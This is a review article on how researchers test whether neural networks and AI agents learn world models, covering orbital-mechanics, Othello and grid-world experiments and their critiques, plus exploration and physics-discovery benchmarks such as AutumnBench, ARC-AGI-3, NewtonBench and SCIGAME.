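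Much of this comes from the RNN with random weights. Its answers were close to random guesses, so its D-IB was 0.99 and its ratio about 23, while no other network's ratio was much above 4.5. Without it, the correlations with accuracy are still negative, at about −0.4 to −0.6. R-IB alone correlates with accuracy in the expected direction (about 0.5 to 0.8), although ten networks are too few to establish much. The two scores are informative when reported separately, but the published correlations don't support the claim that they predict success on new tasks.

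### Grouping boards by their legal moves

If a network doesn't generalize new rules based on the board state, it may be using a simpler representation. Vafa and colleagues suggest that it groups states with the same legal next moves. On the line, it would group positions 2, 3 and 4.

To check this, they calculated D-IB separately for pairs of different states that had the same legal moves and pairs that didn't. In Othello, the transformer's D-IB was 0.46 when the legal moves were the same and 0.63 when they differed. On the line, the figures were 0.63 and 0.71. D-IB was lower for pairs with the same legal moves for all five designs in both worlds.

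They also fine-tuned networks to output the whole Othello board. The predicted board was often wrong, but even then its legal moves frequently matched those of the true board. The networks seemed to recover enough of the board to work out which moves were legal, while getting other squares wrong.

The evidence from the line is weaker, because positions with the same legal moves are also closer together. Positions 2, 3 and 4, which have the same legal moves, are 1.3 steps apart on average, while positions with different legal moves are 2.3 steps apart. A network that confused neighbouring positions would show the same pattern. Boards with the same legal moves may also be more alike in other ways, but a wrong board would be unlikely to have exactly the right legal moves so often by accident.

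### Planets and false laws of gravity

The best-known use of the test is on planetary motion. Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses and could predict them without knowing what caused them. Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of force that also applies to many other problems. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts orbits has learned anything like Newton's law.

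The experimenters simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each. The star's mass ranged from half to five times the Sun's, and the planets did not affect one another. Each training sequence listed the positions of the star and planets either weekly or every six months. The experimenters divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a symbol, then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position.

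The transformer predicted held-out positions accurately. Its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the last position when predicting one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller at 100 steps. Its R² was above 0.9999, which is less impressive than it sounds because the published errors imply that repeating the last position would get about 0.998.

States in this world are continuous, so the experimenters needed a more general form of the test. For inputs x and x′, they define extrapolative predictability as

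−min over h of the average, across datasets D, of ℓ(h(m_D(x)), m_D(x′)),

where m_D is the network after fine-tuning on D, ℓ is a measure of error, and h is a function that tries to convert the prediction for x into the prediction for x′. In this experiment h changes nothing and ℓ is squared error, so the measure is just the average squared difference between the two predictions, with a minus sign. They calculated the same quantity for an oracle, a simple model that receives the true masses, relative positions and relative velocities. If the network extended data as the oracle did, the two would agree for every pair of inputs. They agreed poorly, because the network often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

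The experimenters also fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force on each planet in our own solar system, giving it 1% of the true values as labels. Its predictions were badly wrong. An oracle given the same labels predicted the forces well by averaging those in the two most similar labelled states.

In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the transformer to predict the strength of the force between a planet and its star in thousands of simulated systems. They then ran symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on five separate samples of the transformer's predictions. The true force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The search found a different formula for each sample.

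| Sample | Formula fitted to the transformer's predictions |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

With the oracle's predictions, the search found the true law all five times, so the transformer's predictions did not follow Newton's law. The result is weaker evidence for the paper's further claim that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample, because a search tends to return a different bad formula each time when no short formula fits. The second formula doesn't depend on distance, and its value can vary only between 0.54 and 1.

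The comparison with the oracle is also somewhat unfair because the oracle was given the planet's mass, which cannot be identified from its orbit. A light planet and a heavy one follow almost the same path around a star that barely moves. In the force-strength experiment, Vafa and colleagues addressed this by revealing the force at two moments of every test orbit. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both visibly move, and again revealed two force values per orbit. This transformer did no better, and its fitted law was m₁/eʳ.

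They gave a similar task to the language models o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with ten known force values for each orbit and no hint that the values were forces. Most of the results were poor, but these are 2025 models and the test used only five orbits.

### Bins, accumulating errors and long memory

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blamed the failure on three features of the training method.

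When coordinates are divided into bins, a network starts with an unrelated list of numbers for each bin, so it has to learn that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501. Liu and colleagues examined these lists in the transformer released by Vafa and colleagues and found that a linear fit recovered the coordinates with an R² of only about 0.86. In small experiments on sine waves, 1 − R² was proportional to V^1.33/D^1.15, where V is the number of bins and D is the number of training symbols. Doubling the number of bins therefore made 1 − R² about 2.5 times as large, and the network needed about 2.2 times as much data to make up for it.

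They call the poor map a "deal breaker" for learning gravity, because the force depends on distance. That seems too strong. The fit covers only the network's input vectors, and a network that predicts orbits so accurately must compute positions well enough somewhere.

The alternative to bins is to give the network continuous coordinates, but then small errors accumulate over a long rollout, and the planet may crash into the star or fly off into space. Vafa and colleagues had tried continuous coordinates and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues fixed the problem by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to recover from slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave more accurate orbits than bins at every training set size they tried.

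These changes produced a network that fitted ellipses. To get forces, they also had to shorten the network's memory. If a planet moves for a short time Δt between observations, Newton's laws give approximately

next position = 2 × present position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²,

so the last two positions are enough to predict the next. The table shows how well linear fits recovered two kinds of quantity from the activations of networks that could see either two or 100 past positions.

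| Quantity | Two positions (R²) | 100 positions (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Strength and direction of the force | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Size, shape and orientation of the ellipse | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Liu and colleagues call the network with a short memory Newtonian and the one with a long memory Keplerian. The Keplerian network predicted orbits more accurately, so training for accuracy alone would favour the model they consider less scientific.

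This is good evidence that the training method affects which quantities a network represents, but it doesn't directly address the original test, because Liu and colleagues read the force from activations and did not fine-tune the networks on new tasks. The equation above also shows that the acceleration is roughly a weighted sum of three successive positions. The force will therefore be easy to read from the activations of any network that predicts accurately and keeps the last two positions in them, whether or not the network can use the force for anything else.

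Their simulated world was simpler too. Liu and colleagues acknowledge using one time interval instead of two, but a more important difference is that all their stars had the same mass. In the original world, a planet with the same position and velocity could be orbiting a star of half a solar mass or one ten times heavier. Two positions aren't enough to tell which, so a network would need at least three.

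Simply shortening the original transformer's memory would not have worked. In one week, the Sun's gravity moves the Earth about 0.0145 astronomical units (one unit is the Earth's average distance from the Sun) from where it would have been had it repeated the previous week's movement. Each bin is 0.0143 units wide, so the effect is about one bin for the Earth and about 1/27 of a bin at Jupiter's distance. The network would need many past positions to detect a force this small in the weekly sequences, and in the reply's experiments a long memory led to ellipses.

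### Does fine-tuning damage what it is meant to measure?

A different objection is that the transformer had learned about forces but fine-tuning destroyed that knowledge. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the orbital experiment and compared fine-tuning with a linear fit to the unchanged network. They tested each method on 50 sets of orbits outside the training conditions.

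| Method | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|
| Linear fit to the input positions | 0.45 |
| Linear fit to the unchanged network's activations | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 |

The fully fine-tuned network even predicted a repulsive force for Jupiter. Fine-tuning had changed the deeper layers most, and speed and distance had become harder to decode from them. Internò and colleagues blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the mass of the Sun.

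However, the comparison favours the linear fit in several ways. Its training data covered a variety of stars, while the network was fine-tuned on only one stellar mass. Internò and colleagues fine-tuned at five times the learning rate that Vafa and colleagues found best, which may have damaged the network further. They also chose which layer to read by its performance on the same 50 test sets. Even with these advantages, the fit did badly on Venus, and the best formula from symbolic regression was 0.1/r² plus an unexplained sine term. Narrow data can't explain the original failure on force strength, because Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned that network on 9,000 systems with varied stars.

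Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. For a simulated supernova that the networks had predicted poorly, the linear fit's correlation with the true energy was about 0.2, but fine-tuning raised it to 0.71. The network had presumably learned the answer from the fine-tuning data. This is why the comparison with random weights in the line and Othello experiments is important.

*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) provides independent evidence that the choice of task matters. Park trained a network on seven kinds of question about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two cities or the angle formed by three. The network never received the coordinates, but a clear world map appeared in its activations. Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic and fine-tuned the network on one kind of question about them. Fine-tuning on angles made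 it much better at answering other kinds of question about the new cities, but after fine-tuning on distances it could answer only distance questions about them. The network started with the same map both times, so a failure after fine-tuning does not show that a network had no map.

Vafa and colleagues can reasonably defend their test as a measure of how a network learns, rather than what it contains. People commonly adapt trained networks by fine-tuning them. If fine-tuning destroys a network's knowledge of forces, that knowledge won't help much with the new task, even if a linear fit could have found it beforehand. But the two methods measure different things, so it is misleading to describe a failure to use forces after fine-tuning as "the network has not learned about forces".

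### A failure of one training method

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, come closest to testing whether the original method can be fixed. They kept the 7,000 bins, next-token prediction and a long memory, in a transformer of about the same size. One version predicted each planet's movement relative to its star, and was also trained on a task that linked changes in its activations to the planet's movement. Neither change gave the network any information about forces.

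They then fine-tuned the networks on 25 force values per orbit and measured the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true forces, which is 1 when the directions match and 0 when they are at right angles. The average rose from 0.337 for the plain network to 0.544 for the modified one. This is better but still poor, since a cosine of 0.544 corresponds to an error of 57 degrees. The comparison uses only one training run of each network, but it suggests that bins and a long memory do not fully explain the failure.

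The original finding therefore holds for the method that produced it. A transformer trained to predict binned positions, then fine-tuned in the usual way, can predict orbits very accurately and still fail to apply Newton's law. Changing the training method makes forces much easier to read from a network, so the experiments do not show that transformers in general can't learn about forces. But none of the replies has produced a transformer that passes the original test on orbits.

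It is also debatable whether the network should have learned Newton's law from these data. Vafa and colleagues generated the orbits by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's position on its ellipse at any time without calculating a force. The planets did not affect one another, so every orbit was a perfect ellipse, and a network that learned the ellipses could predict the data without the force law. An experimenter could test which of the two a network had learned by simulating three bodies of similar mass, whose mutual pull would distort the ellipses. A network that used the force law could still predict these orbits well, but one that only fitted ellipses would not.

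## Testing agents that explore an unfamiliar world

In most of the tests described so far, the experimenter chose the learner's data, but an agent that explores a world chooses its own. Its wrong answers can therefore come from poor exploration or poor inference, and the score alone doesn't distinguish the two. Suppose two agents explore a ring of five positions, where moving right from 5 leads back to 1, and are then asked for the smallest number of moves from 5 to 1. One agent never moves right from 5, so it has no evidence that the world is a ring, and it answers 4. The other makes that move and arrives at 1, but ignores the result and also answers 4.

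The generating program can help to distinguish poor exploration from misreading the log, because the experimenter can use it to check whether the agent's log contained enough information to identify the answer. If it didn't, the agent hadn't explored enough. If it did, the agent probably misread the log. The experimenter can also stop the agents from choosing their own data, by giving them all the same observations or by running experiments at random, and see how much the scores change.

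### Exploring first, then acting in a modified world

Warrier and colleagues designed a protocol named WorldTest, which turns an environment-level query (a question about the whole environment) into a task that an agent can attempt. It has six steps:

1. The agent learns what kind of task to expect, for example that it will have to notice a change in the rules, but not which rule will change or when.
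2. The agent explores the original world without any reward. It can reset the world to its starting state at any time, and it decides when to stop.
3. The protocol draws the details of the task at random and builds a modified world with a goal.
4. The agent settles on a policy for acting in that world, using whatever model it has formed.
5. The agent follows this policy for a fixed number of steps.
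6. The protocol scores the agent's behaviour.

Step 3 is a function τ that takes the original world M and the random details ξ and returns a modified world M′, a scoring rule R and a number of steps H. The designers choose τ so that a high score corresponds to a correct answer to the query.

The protocol scores only behaviour, so people and AI systems can take the same test, and nobody has to decide what form a world model should take. However, an agent can still fail through bad planning even if its model is correct, and guessing sometimes lets an agent succeed without a model.

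AutumnBench applies the protocol to the 43 Autumn grid worlds. Seventeen of them involve chance. Each world has three tasks, which makes 129 in all:

- **Masked-frame prediction.** The agent watches a run with parts of the picture hidden and picks the missing part of the last frame from six options.
- **Change detection.** The agent acts in a world where one rule changes partway through, and has to report the earliest step at which the change shows. A late report gets partial credit, and a report before the change gets none.
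- **Planning.** The agent has to bring part of the grid into a target arrangement. It can no longer reset the world.

### How people and 2025 models compared

Warrier and colleagues recruited 517 people online and tested five models from 2025: Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and Qwen3-235B. The human score was higher than every model's in all 43 worlds and on all three kinds of task.

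It is hard to say how large this advantage was for a typical person, because the researchers used the 80th percentile of twenty people's results on each problem as the human score. On a problem marked right or wrong, the 80th percentile is full marks if about five of the twenty succeed. If every person had a 40% chance of solving every such problem, the human score would be about 95%. Each model made only one attempt per problem, so a model with the same 40% chance would average 40%. Even if all twenty people guessed at random among six options, the human score would be full marks on about 23% of problems.

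The researchers chose the percentile to represent an average person who was trying, because some online participants make little effort. That is a reasonable aim, but they ran each model only once because of the cost. Taking the 80th percentile of twenty runs by each model would have made the comparison fairer.

People also explored differently from the models. A reset lets an agent repeat an experiment from the same starting point with one thing changed. People reset at least once in every world, while Claude never reset in 31 of the 43 worlds and o3 never did in three. However, people had more chances to reset, because each world had 60 human attempts and only three by each model. After a reset, people tended to repeat many of their earlier actions. The longest sequence of actions common to both periods averaged 64% on the researchers' scale, compared with 19% to 36% for the models. This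 looks like controlled experimentation, but Warrier and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that resetting caused the better scores.

They also report that resets and waiting made up 25% of people's actions and less than 7% of any model's. This is weaker evidence because they counted distinct actions, so an agent that clicked on many different cells would have a low share of resets even if it reset often.

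Poor inference contributed too. In the prediction tasks, the models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that the test contradicted a rule they had learned, but they usually relied on the old rule anyway.

Scores rose steadily from the cheapest model to the most expensive in 25 of the 43 worlds. Warrier and colleagues conclude that more computation doesn't help in the other 18. However, they compared five different models rather than one model with different amounts of computation, so the effect of computation can't be separated from other differences between the models.

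### ARC-AGI-3 and the effect of the harness

More recent evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based worlds that resemble simple video games. ARC Prize (2026), which runs the benchmark, keeps some of the games hidden so that models can't memorise them. The agent gets no instructions and has to work out both the goal and the rules. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that when the benchmark came out in March 2026, people had solved all 135 worlds and every frontier model scored below 1%. The best model score was 0.50%, according to figures ARC Prize revised in April.

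By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to a task and controls what the model can remember between actions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses features OpenAI designed for its own model to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between actions and condense long histories.

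| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. In the standard harness, it did worse with a little reasoning than with none, perhaps because it then worked things out in its reasoning, which the harness discarded, instead of in its notes.

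A model that loses its reasoning after each action has to write down every rule it discovers or rediscover it. A low score in the standard harness can therefore come from poor note-taking, poor exploration or poor inference. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare companies' models under the same conditions, and argues that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to succeed in it. The adapter better shows what a model can learn when its memory works as designed. ARC Prize now reports both scores.

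Comparisons that mix results from different harnesses are misleading. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 7.8% in the standard harness, which discarded its reasoning after each action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Many reports compared this score with Astra's 99.9%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that the two scores come from different tests and that TNW's own coverage made the same mistake. In the standard harness, the improvement was still very large, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

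The score depends on finishing levels and on the number of actions taken. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. People may therefore no longer be far ahead on AutumnBench, but this result doesn't settle the question, because the ARC-AGI-3 worlds have no randomness and AutumnBench tests knowledge of the rules more directly.

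### Winning without knowing the rules

Winning a game is only indirect evidence of a world model. Suppose a red key opens the exit and a blue key destroys it. An agent that happens to find the red key first can win without learning what the blue one does. Scoring agents by the number of actions they take penalises those that try everything, but it doesn't penalise an agent for not knowing rules it didn't need to win.

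An agent can also know the rules and still play badly. In *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an agent entered a level of one ARC-AGI-3 game with a model that correctly reproduced all 252 moves it had checked. The agent planned its route by hand and took 233 actions to finish the level. When it could use a search program to plan inside its model, it took 65 actions.

Astra's notes are more direct evidence than its score. ARC Prize found that Astra recorded the positions of objects, the effects of controls and its unfinished plans in its own shorthand. One entry gave the turn number, the player's coordinates, whether the player was carrying anything and which way it faced. The game's own state contains much the same information, and anyone with the game's program could check the notes against it line by line.

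### World models written as code

A program is easier to check than notes. When ARC Prize let Astra run code, it wrote a maze solver, a model of moving patrols and a script that compared its predictions with what happened. Zeng and colleagues built this way of working into a harness, Schema, in which a language model repeats four operations:

1. It writes a program that predicts the next observation from the present one and the action.
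2. The harness replays every recorded action through the program and lists the wrong predictions.
3. The harness searches inside the program for actions that reach a chosen target, which can be a goal or an informative experiment.
4. The harness carries out the plan one action at a time and stops as soon as a prediction fails.

This table shows the researchers' scores on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games. The coding harnesses, Claude Code and Codex, also let the model run code and keep notes.

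| Model | Coding harness | Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 62.3% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high effort | 57.4% | 91.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4% | 86.1% |

The researchers reported these results themselves, and the games are public, so the scores aren't comparable with ARC Prize's. Still, the results suggest that the models could already work out the rules but needed help organising what they had learned.

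Removing parts of the harness gives some idea of which ones mattered. On the ten hardest games, Opus 4.8 scored 72.9% with the full harness and 58.8% when it described the rules in prose instead of code. The largest drop, to 52.4%, came from letting the agent continue a plan after a failed prediction. In one game, the agent wrongly assumed that refuelling stations were reusable. Without a check to stop the plan, it took another 42 actions after the first sign that it was wrong, returned to an empty station and ran out of fuel.

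Schema also reduced the number of lives lost during exploration on DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules, where players lose lives for wrong moves. At medium reasoning effort, Astra solved 11 of the 21 public games in the basic harness and lost 96 lives. With Schema, it solved 19 and lost 34 lives.

Schema checks a program only against the agent's own history, though, so a program can pass and still be wrong. The ring of five positions has 15 combinations of position and move. Suppose an agent tries all of them except L at position 1 and R at position 5, then writes a program in which L always subtracts one and R always adds one. The program reproduces all 13 combinations in the agent's history and gets the other two wrong.

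An experimenter with the true program can find this error by running both programs from the same state with the same action, including states the agent never visited. They can also compare the two programs' answers to an environment-level query, such as the smallest number of moves from 5 to 1. These comparisons score the agent's written rules separately from its skill at planning.

A larger world has too many states to compare them all, but the experimenter can sample states the agent has not visited or search for a short sequence of actions after which the agent's program and the true program disagree. The agent may also have described the world with different variables, such as "distance to the wall" instead of a coordinate. In that case, the simplest test is to give both programs the same actions and compare the observations they predict.

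Bai, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *PatchWorld*, address part of the problem without access to the true program. Their system writes world models in Python from recorded play in seven text environments, including household tasks and Wordle. They point out that many programs can reproduce the same recordings, including one that is just a table of what happened after each action, so their system accepts a correction only if it improves predictions on a separate set of recordings. This rejects programs that merely memorise, but it can't reveal a rule that no recording triggered.

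The results also show that the most faithful program is not always the most useful. An agent that used the simpler version to look one step ahead succeeded in 76.4% of tasks, averaged over the seven environments. A version that also stored the exact wording of past observations predicted the text better but led to worse decisions.

### Changing the laws of physics

A language model that correctly predicts how a ball falls may have inferred the rule from experiments or remembered it from a textbook. Several benchmarks try to distinguish these two cases by changing the laws of the simulated world. If a model then outputs the textbook law, its answer is wrong, and the experimenter can prove this from the program.

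NewtonBench, by Zheng and colleagues, alters standard laws from 12 areas of physics while keeping the units consistent, as *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) explains. For example, an alteration could change the exponent in a force law and adjust the units of its constant to match. Each area has three levels of equation difficulty, three versions of the law and three levels of complexity for the surrounding system, which makes 27 tasks per area and 324 in total. The agent chooses values for the inputs and receives the output of the hidden law. It already knows which variables matter, as *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) notes, so it only has to find the formula.

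The main measure is whether the agent's formula is equivalent to the true one, ignoring the values of constants. In *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026), which uses the benchmark, a language model judges equivalence. A second measure compares predictions with true values on 5,000 inputs, using the difference between log(prediction + 1) and log(true value + 1). Adding 1 makes the measure insensitive to errors in small quantities. A prediction that is twice the true value gives a difference of 0.69 when the true value is 1,000, but only 0.001 when the true value is 0.001. A formula that is wrong only where the force is weak could therefore score well on this measure.

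In *DiscoverPhysics*, Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) report that frontier models solved roughly 30% of NewtonBench's complex tasks, and about half as many when the measurements contained a very small amount of noise. They object that the benchmark gives away much of the problem by telling models which variables matter, which a scientist facing a new phenomenon doesn't know in advance.

### Predicting the motion and explaining it

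DiscoverPhysics leaves more for the agent to find. It has 22 simulated worlds of moving particles that follow different kinds of laws from ours. In some, the force fades much faster with distance than gravity does, or reverses direction periodically. Others contain invisible particles or an extra dimension. The agent is told that the laws may be unfamiliar, but not how. In each round, it places test particles, sets their velocities and charges, and receives noisy measurements of their paths.

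At the end, the agent submits a short written explanation and a program that predicts motion. It passes a world only if the program's squared error on new particles is below 10% of the variance of their paths and the explanation scores at least 0.9 out of 1. Claude Opus 4.6 marks the explanation against a human-written guide for that world.

Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26.4% of worlds on a single attempt and GPT-5.5 passed 21.7%. The best open model, Qwen3.5-397B, passed 4.5%. Wiemann and colleagues' statement that the strongest agents pass about half of the worlds refers to Opus 4.7 and counts a world as passed if any of five attempts succeeded. The single-attempt figure is the better guide because someone investigating a real phenomenon would not know which of the five attempts to believe.

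To separate exploration from inference, the researchers also ran versions in which the program placed the test particles at random. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did better when they chose their own experiments. For Opus, the advantage grew with the number of rounds. GPT-5.5's explanations stopped improving after four rounds even though its predictions kept getting more accurate, which suggests it was adjusting the numbers in a law it had already chosen.

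For the open models, it made little difference who chose the experiments. Wiemann and colleagues take this as a sign that these models don't make good use of their experiments. The comparison can't show whether the models chose badly or couldn't learn from good choices. Giving them the experiments Opus chose would help answer that.

### Do models follow the evidence or the familiar law?

*SCIGAME* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) uses matched pairs of worlds to test whether a model failed because it relied on a familiar law, which none of these scores shows directly. The two worlds in each pair have the same inputs, outputs and limits on experiments, but one follows a published law and the other follows an altered version, with changed coefficients or exponents, an added nonlinear term or a new interaction between inputs. Twenty pairs use classical laws, and 24 use relations from papers published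 between April and September 2026.

In the easier task, the model receives both formulas and must work out which one holds. In the harder task, it must find the formula itself. The table shows how often seven of the nine models submitted exactly the right formula for the classical laws after seeing four observations that the experimenters chose.

| Model | Choosing, familiar law | Choosing, altered law | Finding, familiar law | Finding, altered law |
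|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 81.7% | 88.3% | 66.7% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.3% | 96.7% | 65.0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 63.3% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.3% | 85.0% | 60.0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90.0% | 40.0% | 55.0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 91.7% | 48.3% | 53.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 81.7% | 38.3% | 48.3% | 0% |

The first two columns are the best evidence on this question, because the model has both formulas and the same amount of data in each. Luna, DeepSeek and Qwen did far worse when the altered law was the true one, so familiarity probably influenced their answers more than the observations did. GPT-5.5, Sol and Astra did about equally well either way, so they relied on the observations when given both formulas.

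The more striking zeros in the last column may reflect too little data, because countless formulas fit four observations. A model that knows the textbook law can use it to choose among them, but a model facing an invented law can't, even if its priors don't interfere. With the familiar laws, GPT-5.5's predictions scored 0.655 from prior knowledge alone, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and 0.998 after four observations. Zhao and colleagues suggest a different explanation for the zeros, that familiar priors may keep models from accepting altered laws.

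Requiring the exact formula also hides partial success. On the familiar classical laws, Astra's predictions scored 0.999, but only two thirds of its formulas were exactly right. Zhao and colleagues found that the strongest models often fitted the data with polynomials instead of looking for a physical relation. Such polynomials can predict well within the tested range without being the correct law.

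When models could run their own experiments, the stronger ones made more progress on altered laws. In the worlds from recent papers, Sol's prediction score rose from 0.480 with four fixed observations to 0.792 when it chose its own experiments, and Astra's rate of exact formulas rose from 9.7% to 16.7%. But Terra's prediction score fell from 0.426 to 0.060. An experiment ended once a model's stated confidence in its leading hypothesis passed a threshold, so some models may have stopped too early because they were overconfident.

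In a further comparison, Astra's predictions for altered laws were accurate enough in 65.3% of attempts when it was given eight fixed observations, and in 30.6% when it chose its own experiments. This appears to favour fixed observations even for Astra, but attempts not finished within eight steps counted as failures in the second figure, even if the agent was still sensibly collecting data.

Evidence from other fields suggests that the difficulty extends beyond altered physics. Wiemann and colleagues cite an analysis by Ríos-García and colleagues, which examined records of AI agents' reasoning in eight scientific domains. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of the records and revised a belief after a refutation in only 26%, even though some reached correct answers.

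### Exploring without being told what to look for

In all of these benchmarks, the agent is told that there is a law to find. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang et al., 2026) removes this hint. Its system, LongChang, places a model in a simulated room with balls and boxes that it can push, throw and lift. The model can also design apparatus, such as a pendulum or a weighing platform. It is instructed to explore freely and report what it learns, with a limit of 100 turns.

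Fourteen of the 15 rooms each have one altered law, and the other follows ordinary physics. In one room, an object's downward acceleration is inversely proportional to the square root of its mass, so a ball with four times the mass accelerates half as fast. In another, a steady force drives a red ball north, but pushing or throwing any object switches the force off for a while.

A report counts as a discovery only if it identifies the whole law, including when it applies, and the recorded experiments support all of the report's claims. GPT-6.1 Sol judges both criteria, with access to the true law and the full record. GPT-6 Astra made discoveries in 16.7% of runs, and the other 11 models made none.

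The percentages are consistent with three runs in each altered room, or 42 reports per model. On that basis, Astra identified the law in eight reports and Claude Opus 5 in seven, but 41 of Astra's reports passed the check on evidence and none of Opus 5's did. Opus 5 explored for about twice as long, so it may have made more claims, any of which could fail the check. The judge also comes from the same company as the only successful model, and no person checked its verdicts.

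The records show several kinds of failure. In the room with the northward force, Gemini 3.7 Flash saw the red ball start moving by itself but carried on with its planned tests. Astra dropped its plan, measured the delay and found that pushing the blue ball also reset the delay. In another room, Astra correctly reported that two red balls attracted each other, but didn't work out how the force varied with distance or whether it applied to other red balls.

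Good experiments could settle such questions quickly. In one room, a red ball and a blue ball swapped colours when they collided, and swapped back when they collided again. This could mean that the balls exchange colours, or that each one flips between red and blue. Astra collided two red balls and both stayed red, which ruled out flipping.

When Yang and colleagues told Astra that the laws might be altered and gave it a clue about each room, its discovery rate rose from 16.7% to 28.6%. With 42 reports in each condition, this difference could be due to chance. Astra still failed in over 70% of runs with a clue, so failing to notice that something was odd can't have been the only obstacle. Raising the limit from 100 turns to 500 made no real difference, because Astra usually stopped after about 40 turns.

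The room with ordinary physics tested for the opposite mistake. Of 36 reports on it, the judge rejected 13 for claiming altered laws that weren't there or for explaining ordinary behaviour without enough support. For instance, DeepSeek Flash gave a ball equal pushes on two surfaces, saw it travel further on a grey tile and concluded that the tile had less friction, but the tile was only decoration. The ball had already been moving before each push.

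## How far results carry over to models of the real world

Experimenters study synthetic worlds, such as a walker moving along five positions, to learn about models of weather, traffic or language, for which no one has the generating program. Whether a result carries over depends partly on how closely the synthetic world resembles the real one, but more on what someone wants to conclude from the result.

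### Four kinds of conclusion

Evidence that a failure can happen carries over most easily. Vafa and colleagues' Manhattan networks produced almost perfect routes without a coherent map. This one case refutes the general claim that a model that predicts well must have learned the structure of its world, whatever the real world is like. Concluding that a particular real model fails in the same way also requires evidence that the cause is present. The likely cause in Manhattan was training data that left out many legal turns. A navigation model trained only on efficient drivers' routes might therefore have the same problem, but there is less reason to suspect one trained on journeys of every kind.

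A ranking of models or methods carries over to the real world only if whatever gives one model its advantage in the synthetic world also matters in the real one, and no other difference outweighs it. Rankings can change even from one synthetic world to another. MoSim was the most accurate model on three of four physics tasks but by far the worst at Pong. Algorithms for finding causal graphs lost their lead when experimenters rescaled the simulated variables.

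Error rates are even harder to carry over, because they depend on how often each kind of situation occurs. Suppose a model gets 2% of ordinary situations wrong and 40% of unusual ones. If 5% of situations in the synthetic world are unusual, its error rate is 3.9%. If 25% are unusual in the real world, the same model's error rate there is 11.5%. An experimenter who knows the real-world mix of situations can correct for this, but only if the error rate within each kind of situation is the same in both worlds.

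Experimenters can also use a synthetic world to check whether a test method detects what it is meant to detect. They can plant a known flaw and see whether the method finds it, or run the method on an untrained network, where it should find nothing. A method that fails these checks is hard to trust anywhere else. A method that passes may still fail on a real model, which might store the same information in a form the method can't read. The method may also need facts that only the synthetic world's program can supply. For example, the sequence compression test needs pairs of runs that end in exactly the same state, and for most real systems nobody can be sure of finding such a pair.

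### Simulated and real robot trials

The most direct measurements of whether rankings and error rates carry over come from robotics, where researchers can test the same policy in a simulator and on a physical robot. These studies evaluate control policies rather than world models. Their simulators also imitate particular real scenes, so the results apply more to careful replicas than to grid worlds.

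Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, introduced SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes used only to test policies that had learned from real robots. To make the simulation realistic enough, they adjusted the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints until the arm followed recorded movements. They also put photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects and copied real textures onto the objects and the arm.

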